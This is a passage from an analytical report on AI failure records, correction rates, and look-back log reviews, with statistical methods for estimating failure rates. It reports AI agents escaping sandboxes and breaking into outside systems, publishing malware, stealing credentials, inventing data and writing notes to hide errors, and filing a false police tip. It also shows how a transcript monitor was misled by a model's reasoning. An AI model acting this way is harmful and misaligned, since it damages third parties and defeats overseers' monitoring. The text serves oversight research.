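OpenAI later measured the milder form in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied its next main model in August. On a fixed set of messages likely to draw out sycophantic answers, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. The version of GPT-4o still in service after the rollback therefore had a good deal of sycophancy left to remove. OpenAI didn't give the underlying frequencies, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy was before or after. It had also used sycophancy scores as a reward while training GPT-5, so tests with similar scoring may favour that model.

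More serious cases also came to light later. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March 2025, before the faulty update. The company's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper's finding that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not establish how much sycophancy contributed to each crisis.

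OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that another update, on 3 October, reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent.

How well OpenAI corrected sycophancy depends on which failure is counted. The company corrected the extreme flattery of the April update about five days after the release began. For sycophancy in ChatGPT generally, the first quantified reduction came more than three months after the rollback and was partial. A list of corrected failures would probably include the April update because that failure had a date, a public outcry and a clear ending.

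But the case also counts against a simple version of the selection hypothesis, because OpenAI did reduce the milder form of sycophancy. Its staff had discussed sycophancy for some time but had not included it in pre-release checks, and they began adding tests for it after the rollback. The conspicuous failure seems to have helped them deal with a diffuse one. Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly count this as a success, though it is less reassuring about diffuse failures that never have a conspicuous version.

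### Silent fixes and lasting scandals

A silent fix is a correction that a developer or deployer makes without publicly disclosing the failure. If companies silently fix most diffuse failures, the apparent correction rate could be too low. Outsiders can't count silent fixes from the public record, and the accounts OpenAI and Anthropic have published of their own failures give no totals. The evidence on how common silent fixes are is therefore indirect.

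Any of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o could have fixed faults that the public never heard about. In the year after it launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, many of which combined small adjustments. It didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. The updates could also have introduced faults, as the April one did.

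There is better evidence that developers work on faults that have caused no scandal. The GPT-5 report covers several that individual users could easily miss. OpenAI checked answers to prompts typical of real use and found that the main GPT-5 model made false factual claims 26 per cent less often than GPT-4o. It also tested whether models would report that they couldn't finish a task. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tools a task required, its earlier reasoning model o3 gave deceptive answers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the GPT-5 reasoning model. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, the rate fell from 47 to 17 per cent.

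OpenAI published these fixes, so they weren't silent, but they make it hard to believe that developers correct almost no diffuse failures. They also don't justify a figure like 95 per cent, because most of the improvements are partial and the same report lists things that got worse. The main GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content low in severity. The company promised further work on both.

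The report also covers only the faults that OpenAI chose to measure. Unrecorded failures include some that a company knows about and others that nobody has noticed, and insiders can deliberately fix only those they notice. In the invented example, the record overstates the true correction rate unless developers correct at least 90 per cent of diffuse failures. If they fixed 95 per cent of the ones they noticed, they would have to notice about 95 per cent of all diffuse failures to reach that level. If they noticed only 30 per cent, they would correct fewer than 29 per cent, and the true rate would be about 35 per cent. Some unnoticed faults disappear by accident when a developer replaces a model, which would raise these figures somewhat.

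Promptly corrected failures can also be less likely to enter the record than uncorrected ones, because they do not last as long. Suppose a fault has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the record on each day that it continues. If engineers fix it after two days, its total chance is about 2 per cent, but if they leave it for 300 days, the chance is about 95 per cent. The AIID usually excludes events in which a safeguard worked, which has a similar effect.

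News coverage may strengthen this effect. Journalists have more to write about when a company refuses to fix a fault, victims keep coming forward or a lawsuit drags on than when engineers fix a problem within hours. The New York Times investigation of ChatGPT, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, appeared nearly seven months after the rollback, when the consequences for users were still news. One case can't establish how strong this tendency is, but it is a reason to expect that some parts of the record, especially those built from long-running scandals, overrepresent uncorrected failures.

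The overall direction of the bias therefore depends on the mix of failures. The link seems more likely to be positive for faults that developers discover mainly through public complaints, and negative for faults that their own monitoring catches early.

### Responses in the AI Incident Database

The apparent rate of 87 per cent in the example is invented, and the incident databases don't contain a real figure to replace it. The closest is a tag that the AIID's editors began using in 2023 to mark reports of a response to an incident. In a March 2025 copy of the database, Richards and colleagues found the tag on 163 of 4,743 reports. The tagged reports belonged to 48 of the 962 incidents, or 5 per cent.

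Even this figure overstates how often companies responded officially. At the time, the database defined a response as an official public statement from someone allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system, a narrower definition than the editors use now. Richards and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the tagged reports did not meet it. They count only five that did. The paper gives the total as 163 in one place and 64 in another, but 163 fits the 97 per cent.

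Some of the other tagged reports quoted companies answering a journalist or regulator, often by blaming someone else. For example, after a hospital found that a sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could tailor it. Many more tagged reports described what victims, parents or politicians did. One incident, in which fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, had 21 such reports. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of tagged incidents. The tag seems to have depended more on public controversy than on whether anyone repaired a system.

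An official response is not necessarily a correction. Richards and colleagues describe official responses to incidents involving a shopping-centre security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy, historically inaccurate images from Google's Gemini, and the chatbot Tay. The companies said they intended to improve but didn't explain what they would do differently. A report on the Detroit police came closer to documenting a correction. After three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, the force changed how it used facial recognition.

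An incident without a tag may still have been corrected. A company can fix a fault without comment, or announce the fix in a technical note that journalists don't cover. The editors began tagging years after the first incidents entered the database, and someone must find and submit a report of the response. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues about giving up the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. News of a fix can easily appear after that.

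The 5 per cent figure is therefore not a correction rate, and nothing in these data shows that developers correct most recorded failures. This weakens the optimistic argument even before accounting for selection. To measure the apparent rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of database entries, trace what happened to each underlying fault, and report separately the cases they couldn't trace.

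### Worst-case bounds

Even an accurate apparent rate would leave the true rate very uncertain. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to express such uncertainty without assuming anything about the missing cases. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend it for studying whether greater automation leads to more harm using data from incident databases, and note that the range of possible answers widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. The same reasoning applies to correction rates.

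In the example where the true rate was 27 per cent, the record contained 418 of 10,000 failures, or 4.2 per cent, and developers had corrected about 364 of those 418. From the record alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.6 per cent, if developers corrected none of the unrecorded failures, to 99.5 per cent, if they corrected all of them. This range is about 96 percentage points wide because about 96 per cent of the failures are unrecorded. Even if editors entered all 1,000 conspicuous failures, more than doubling the record, the range would still be about 90 points wide.

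Further assumptions can narrow the range. If developers correct unrecorded failures no more often than recorded ones, the true rate can't exceed 87 per cent. If they correct at least half of the unrecorded failures, it can't fall below about 52 per cent. Critics of iterative deployment will find the first assumption plausible, and defenders the second. Neither can be checked against the record alone, because both concern failures outside it.

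Calculating the bounds also requires the total number of failures, which can be made up for an example but is hard to find in practice. If the same 418 entries came from 40,000 failures, the lowest possible true rate would be 0.9 per cent. Organisations that deploy AI systems hold their own audit data, and Srivastava and Sah consider partnerships with them the most direct way to obtain such totals.

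## What developers found when they searched old logs

Developers' stored logs contain some failures that are missing from the public record. A look-back review searches these logs for failures that nobody noticed when they happened. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both searched the past logs of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps without supervision. Both found that agents had entered other organisations' computer systems weeks or months earlier. Most of the cases come from tests and training, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary use. But they give unusually direct evidence of how long a developer can overlook a serious failure and how much a search can miss.

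### Anthropic's three searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had done anything similar in its own cybersecurity tests. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but some of the test machines did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

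Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and identified three incidents the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the three incidents accounted for six of them. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

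The earliest of these incidents dated from April. When Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, it could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything. In the PyPI case, the registry's security systems had removed the package after about an hour, but nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that anyone traced it to an AI model before the company came forward. Of the six filters, the upload passed detection but not attribution.

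On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, the stored records of each run, because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

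Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and training logs. Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

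### Coverage error and detection error

The July search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75 per cent. This is an upper estimate of its sensitivity, the share of all such incidents that it found, because any still undiscovered would increase the total but not the number the search found. If there were six, the search found half. The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few cases. Even if no others exist and each incident had the same independent chance of being found, this result is compatible with a chance anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent.

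How complete the search was also depends on whether one counts runs or failure patterns. It found six of the seven runs and arguably the only pattern, since all four incidents happened in tests that the same partner had built and that had internet access by mistake. Halting the tests on 23 July therefore stopped the pattern, even though the search had missed a run. But Anthropic could not notify the organisations the early Opus 4.6 had attacked until it had found that run.

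The July search missed the fourth incident because of a coverage error, meaning that it never reached the place where the failure was stored. A complete list of tests with internet access would have helped. A search can also make a detection error, where it reaches the right place but overlooks the failure. Because the July search never reached this failure, the miss is not evidence of how well it recognised failures in the transcripts it did examine. The two errors compound, so a search that covers 80 per cent of incidents and recognises 90 per cent of those will find 72 per cent.

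OpenAI made detection errors while monitoring its own training runs. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an agent that got past network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. When OpenAI looked further, it found that other agents had reached outside services by the same route and that its monitors had underrated the severity of some of these cases. In some, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had counted as evidence that it never got out, even though its requests had reached outside services. OpenAI was already monitoring the relevant logs in these cases but misinterpreted them.

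Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts greatly reduced coverage error, but detection error was still possible at both stages. Claude never reviewed the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside. This seems reasonable for break-ins over the internet, because such an attack would normally leave an address in the log. But it means the scan provides no information about failures that need no internet access, such as a model inventing its results.

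The scan found nothing else as severe, but how reassuring that is depends on the scan's sensitivity. If it had a chance s of finding any given incident, and k more incidents existed, the chance of finding none of them would be (1 − s)^k. It would miss two hidden incidents 1 per cent of the time if s were 90 per cent, and 25 per cent of the time if s were 50 per cent. The scan found all four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence that s is high, because its designers already knew what those incidents looked like. Planting unfamiliar faults in the logs would be a better test.

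### Why similar searches can miss the same failures

The formula also assumes that the scan misses incidents independently of one another. If it cannot detect a certain kind of incident, it will miss all of them, however many there are. The same problem limits what a repeated search can add. If two searches each miss 30 per cent of incidents for unrelated reasons, together they will miss only 9 per cent, but if they miss the same incidents, the second search will find nothing new.

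AI tools that review other models' transcripts are likely to share some blind spots, since they read the same text and may misread it in the same way. Anthropic found an example when testing whether one of its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. This monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts after the event, and a second filter then checks what it flags. In the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, so Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces as it works, Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

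The monitor flagged the research model's break-in, but probably only because the model had mentioned the harm it was causing. When researchers reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. The monitor might well have missed the same incident if the model had never noticed that anything was wrong.

Anthropic's staff had also relied too much on the models' reasoning. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, partly because Claude had referred to the real internet as a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. By then, its researchers had altered the evidence in the transcripts, rerun the models, and found that making the surroundings look more real barely changed what Mythos 5 did unless the evidence was unambiguous.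 They now attribute the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

Under the new diagnosis, cutting off internet access is only a partial correction, because it fixes the operational fault but leaves the models as reckless as before. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Both rates are far lower than Mythos 5's, but higher than the 22 per cent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because the automated test tries to provoke harmful behaviour, and that the exact ranking is unreliable.

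Outside investigators could reduce the risk of shared blind spots. Anthropic has given METR access to its staff and to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it concerns the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation of the break-ins. METR does not appear to have published findings on the break-ins yet. In August, METR (2026) also reported that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. As with Anthropic's July search, the lack of findings does not show how much the scan covered.

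### Delays in discovery and disclosure

OpenAI discovered one incident after a similar lag. On 18 June, one of its agents, while looking for information on public spending on medicines, gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal and opened public and private files. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian officials said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data.

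OpenAI published six more cases on 16 September, along with a new policy on disclosing such incidents. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of them. In one, a model looking for income data found access keys that other people had left exposed online and used one. It failed to get the data and made up the figures. In the other, an unreleased model wrote stray instructions into its own working notes, including one to ignore the developer's messages.

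Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October, after another internal review. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* reports that a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing during a test involving randomly selected websites. Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

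| Case (2026) | Happened | Developer found it | Outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | By 9 September |
| OpenAI model uses exposed access keys | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September |
| OpenAI model writes stray instructions | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September |
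| Claude submits false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

Developers took between ten days and about seven months to discover these failures. They found the access-key case fastest, but it was not disclosed until almost four months later. Typical delays are probably longer than the table suggests, because it can include only failures that developers have already found. A failure from July 2026 that takes a year to find cannot appear in any such table before July 2027.

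Outsiders reported some of OpenAI's failures before the company did. TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* relays a Reuters story, based on the work of independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, that OpenAI's agents were scanning Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as 13 May, two months before the break-in. Reuters had also revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the hijackings until Reuters reported them. A look-back review cannot fix that kind of gap in the record, because the developer already knows about the failure.

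One of the September cases was a diffuse failure. When a task grows too long for a model to handle at once, the model writes a summary to continue from. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used these summaries to tell its continuation to hide mistakes. In one summary, after failing to find some historical data, it proposed inventing plausible values and admitting this only if the user asked. A monitor detected the behaviour on 9 July, about 40 days after the training run had ended. OpenAI then found it in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it had monitored from that model's training, and in 0.27 per cent of those from the later GPT-6 Astra. A look-back review can therefore measure a diffuse failure if someone thinks to look for it. The percentages apply only to those training runs, and OpenAI cautions that its six reports don't measure how often its models misbehave.

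### How the public record describes agent failures

If look-back reviews uncover many failures that would otherwise stay hidden, public lists of agent failures might reflect this. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), compiled by researchers at the software company Anaconda, is the most suitable list so far. The researchers searched 17 kinds of public source, including security advisories, court records and the press, merged 602 candidates into 487 records, and sorted the records by how each event surfaced.

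More than half the records, 285, came from security researchers who had reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only five of these involved actual harm. Another 110 described attacks or attempted attacks in the real world. The remaining 92 were safety failures, in which an agent went wrong with no attacker involved, and 87 of these (about 95 per cent) caused actual harm. That share seems far too high for agent mistakes in general. More likely, people seldom publicise a mistake that did no damage, whereas look-back reviews find many minor ones.

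A single source can noticeably change the registry's figures. Kumar and colleagues focus on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 24 per cent of these involved harm. One website supplied 75 of the records, none involving harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31 per cent. Kumar and colleagues could not analyse whether safeguards worked, because public sources report too little about it, so the registry can't provide a correction rate either. They also warn that duplicate reports cannot be used to estimate how many failures nobody disclosed or found, because their sources overlap and are not random samples.

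### How much the searches support the selection hypothesis

The four Claude incidents fit the hypothesis in a way the earlier, diffuse examples did not, because each was a distinct event with an identifiable victim. All four were serious, yet they stayed out of the record for months. Serious harm evidently does not make a failure conspicuous if the victim does not notice it and the developer does not read its logs.

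The searches also suggest that finding incidents depends partly on attention. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had broken out of their test environments. Anthropic had also described milder versions of recklessness and biased reasoning in its own safety reports. But the company says it began its search in response to OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, when the January incident was about six months old. As with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a conspicuous failure led developers to less visible ones, but this time the search depended on a rival having a public accident and admitting to it.

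Anthropic's wide scan of 481 million transcripts found no fifth incident of that severity, which is evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, that the known failures are a small fraction of the equally serious ones. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because most of those transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone. The six affected runs among those Anthropic reviewed in July amount to about one in 23,500, but many of the reviewed runs may also have had no open connection. Still, unless the scan had a serious blind spot, Anthropic has probably found most of the break-ins in the logs it searched.

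The same can't yet be said of OpenAI. It has notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and it expects its review to take months. On 16 October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical. It neither discovered nor disclosed those two until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

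The number of known, less serious cases at Anthropic has also grown. Its October report described four types of unintended behaviour, which affected the White House and other government bodies, among others. The company called these cases "significantly less severe" than the break-ins. They are consistent with the wide scan, which ruled out only cases at least as severe as the original four. They suggest that the unobserved share is larger among milder failures, as the selection hypothesis would predict.

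The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that hardly any other company could run a search that large, and that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident. A developer that never searches will have fewer failures to report than one that searches thoroughly, and may look safer as a result.

These findings don't transfer directly to ordinary use. In the four break-ins, the models were instructed to attack a target and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic tested those safeguards on the first three incidents and found that its cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three. It considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack.

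Failures in ordinary use may be easier to discover because users can complain, but Anthropic's limits on reading users' conversations make discovery harder. Searching for these failures would also be harder, because a break-in usually leaves a web address that software can find among hundreds of millions of transcripts, whereas a slightly wrong answer about a medicine looks much like a correct one.

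## Estimating failure rates from random samples of use

Anthropic and OpenAI searched their old logs after an alarm, and they looked mainly for one kind of failure. An auditor can instead pick conversations or automated decisions at random, without waiting for an alarm, then examine each one and count how many went wrong. A slightly wrong answer about a tax form is then as likely to be picked as a death threat, although only the threat would make the news.

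A simple random sample gives every conversation the same probability of inclusion, so the covariance that distorts the apparent correction rate is zero. The remaining error comes from luck, which matters less as the sample grows, and from mistakes in judging the conversations, which a larger sample does not reduce.

### From a definition to a total

The auditor first needs a definition of failure that different people would apply in the same way, and this can be hard to write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the failure rate depends partly on which experts the auditor asks.

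Next, the auditor draws the sample from a complete list of the system's usage logs over some period. If the list leaves out some logs, the estimate doesn't cover them, even if the sample is random.

A random sample doesn't have to give every conversation an equal chance of selection. When failures are rare, an auditor can use software to flag suspicious conversations, then examine, say, a random one in 10 of those and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each failure found among the flagged conversations counts as 10, and each failure found among the rest counts as 1,000. News coverage also overrepresents dramatic failures, but nobody knows by how much, so nobody can reweight it in the same way.

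A person or a program must then label each sampled conversation, and there are usually too many for people to read. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to label content that may break a platform's rules. Its typical settings require 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each policy area, enough to detect a relative change of about 5 to 6.5 per cent in how common violations are.

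After correcting for labelling errors, the auditor multiplies the failure rate by total use and compares the result with the record. If the corrected rate is 0.05 per cent and people held 100 million conversations, there were about 50,000 failures. If the record contains 50 of them, the unobserved share is 99.9 per cent.

A random sample of conversations contains individual failures, and identifying patterns from them takes more work. A fault that spoils one conversation in 1,000 is 100 times as likely to appear in each sampled conversation as one that spoils one in 100,000, so the patterns found in the sample are disproportionately common ones. To learn whether developers correct failures, an auditor can take a second sample later and check whether each fault has become rarer.

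### Choosing a denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities for failure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers self-driving cars the one field of AI where the number of opportunities is easy to get, because companies and regulators know how many miles the cars drive. In hiring, which is more typical, an estimated 99 per cent of the 500 largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, because neither employers nor software vendors have to report the number.

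Sampling from logs solves part of this problem, since whoever holds the logs can count them, but the auditor still has to choose what to count. Santoro lists three options for hospitals: AI model outputs, clinical decisions informed by a model's recommendation, and patient encounters in which an AI system was active. Suppose that AI contributed to harm in 10 of 1,000 hospital stays, and that each stay involved five AI-informed decisions and 200 model outputs. The failure rate is then 1 per cent of stays, 0.2 per cent of decisions or 0.005 per cent of outputs.

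Published figures for chatbots also depend on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01 per cent of messages do. Quoting the first figure as a share of messages would overstate that share sevenfold.

Rates from safety tests have a different denominator again. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model broke the harassment policy in about 18 per cent of a set of deliberately difficult conversations. For ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056 per cent of the model's turns would break the same policy. Most of those turns have nothing to do with harassment, so dividing one rate by the other doesn't show how much harder the test was.

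### Correcting for labelling errors

A classifier that labels conversations can miss real failures, which limits its sensitivity, and it can also flag acceptable conversations. Its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it leaves alone. The flagged rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

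true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 1 per cent of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.995. The true failure rate is 0.005 / 0.795, or about 0.63 per cent. In 100,000 conversations, about 629 would be failures, and the classifier would flag 503 of them. It would also flag about 497 of the 99,371 acceptable conversations, so nearly half its flags would be false alarms.

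When failures are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. If specificity were 0.999 in this example, the true rate would be 1.13 per cent. If it were 0.990, false alarms could account for every flag and the estimate would be zero. To measure a specificity of about 0.995 to within 0.001, an auditor would have to run the classifier on roughly 19,000 conversations already known to be acceptable.

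OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and a test is right 99 per cent of the time for both the sick and the healthy, then among a million people the test will flag 99 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy.

### When a sample contains no failures

Finding no failures in a sample does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random conversations include no failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A sample of n conversations with no failures is therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

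| Conversations examined, with no failures | Highest compatible rate | Failures this allows in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.0002% | 200 |

The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every failure in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 80 per cent of failures and finds none in a sample of 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.0375 per cent, or 37,500 failures in 100 million conversations.

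Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare, severe failures. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. If the company had examined 10,000 runs at random, it would have had about a 64 per cent chance of seeing none of the six. An auditor who knows what a break-in looks like will find more by searching every log for it, as Anthropic did. Random samples are more useful for failures that are common but unremarkable.

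### The self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues had no random sample of conversations about suicide and self-harm, so they used published figures to estimate that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million such conversations in the US in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues started from ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 per cent were in the United States, and ChatGPT received between 60 and 75 per cent of web traffic to the main chatbots. They multiplied ChatGPT's users by the US share and divided by ChatGPT's share of traffic to estimate the weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from about 34 million to about 243 million. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent for signs of suicidal planning or intent applies to all these users, about 50,000 people a week showed such signs at the start of the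 period and 365,000 at the end. Summed over each year, this gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. For 2024, they assumed that 60 per cent of these went wrong, which gives the estimate of 2.4 million failed conversations. For 2025, they used the falling failure rates from OpenAI's later tests.

The final multiplication is the weakest step, because OpenAI warns that error rates from its deliberately challenging tests are "not representative of average production traffic". Its results also differ on how much the models improved. Clinicians who graded replies to difficult conversations found 52 per cent fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, whereas the assumed fall from 60 to 8 per cent is a drop of 87 per cent. If the clinicians' ratio were right and the updated model still failed 8 per cent of the time, GPT-4o's rate would be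 about 17 per cent. The total for 2024 would be about 700,000, and most of the apparent improvement between the two years would disappear.

The assumed improvement during autumn 2025 has better support. In Mengesha and colleagues' figures, the error rate falls from 20 to 8 per cent, and OpenAI estimated that the rate in real use fell by 65 per cent after its October update. But OpenAI did not publish the rate before or after the update, either of which would have replaced the weakest number in the calculation.

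Other steps could make the estimate too low. OpenAI's 0.15 per cent covers explicit signs of planning or intent, but the estimate is meant to include people who mention suicidal thoughts without a plan. The figure also counts people, so someone who has five such conversations in a week counts once. OpenAI said the figure came from an initial analysis, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this single figure from October 2025 to two whole years.

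They also had to apply one company's figures to the whole market. By May 2026, Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Character AI, where people talk to invented characters, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. Such services are popular with teenagers and designed to be agreeable, so their error rates could well be higher than ChatGPT's.

Mengesha and colleagues allow for a twofold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 to 8 million for 2025. That range seems too narrow, given that the error rate comes from hand-picked hard cases. They are more interested in the trend, which a constant bias would not change, but even there they give only a 59 per cent probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

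The comparison with the record also has a weakness. The AI Incident Database's 12 matching entries for 2025 represent at most about 110,000 instances, nearly all from two composite entries. One of these relies on OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thinking, which counts people at risk rather than bad replies. The estimate's 0.15 per cent comes from the same statement, so neither number can be used to check the other. In the OECD's monitor, 77 entries matched for 2025, but only three separate individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories.

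A random sample could replace most of these assumptions. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, so a million random messages would include about 500 such messages. If 8 per cent of the replies to those were bad, an auditor would find about 40 bad replies, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third of its true value. Each company would have to sample its own chatbot's messages, because nobody else has them.

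### Developers' samples of real traffic

Developers have published a few studies of this kind on other failures. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported how often its models deceived users in a large set of conversations representative of real use. A reply counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. A monitor that read the models' chains of thought flagged about 4.8 per cent of replies from the older reasoning model o3 and about 2.1 per cent from a nearly final version of GPT-5's reasoning model.

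OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. The monitor's sensitivity was 84 per cent, and its precision (the share of flagged replies that are deceptive) was 81 per cent. If both figures held for real traffic, the misses and false alarms would almost cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6 and 2.0 per cent.

But precision depends on how common deception is in the test set, and OpenAI doesn't give that share. If a tenth of the set was deceptive, the published figures imply a specificity of about 0.978. The correction then lowers o3's rate to 3.2 per cent, and false alarms could account for all of GPT-5's flags. At the other extreme, if the monitor raised no false alarms in real traffic, GPT-5's rate would be 2.5 per cent.

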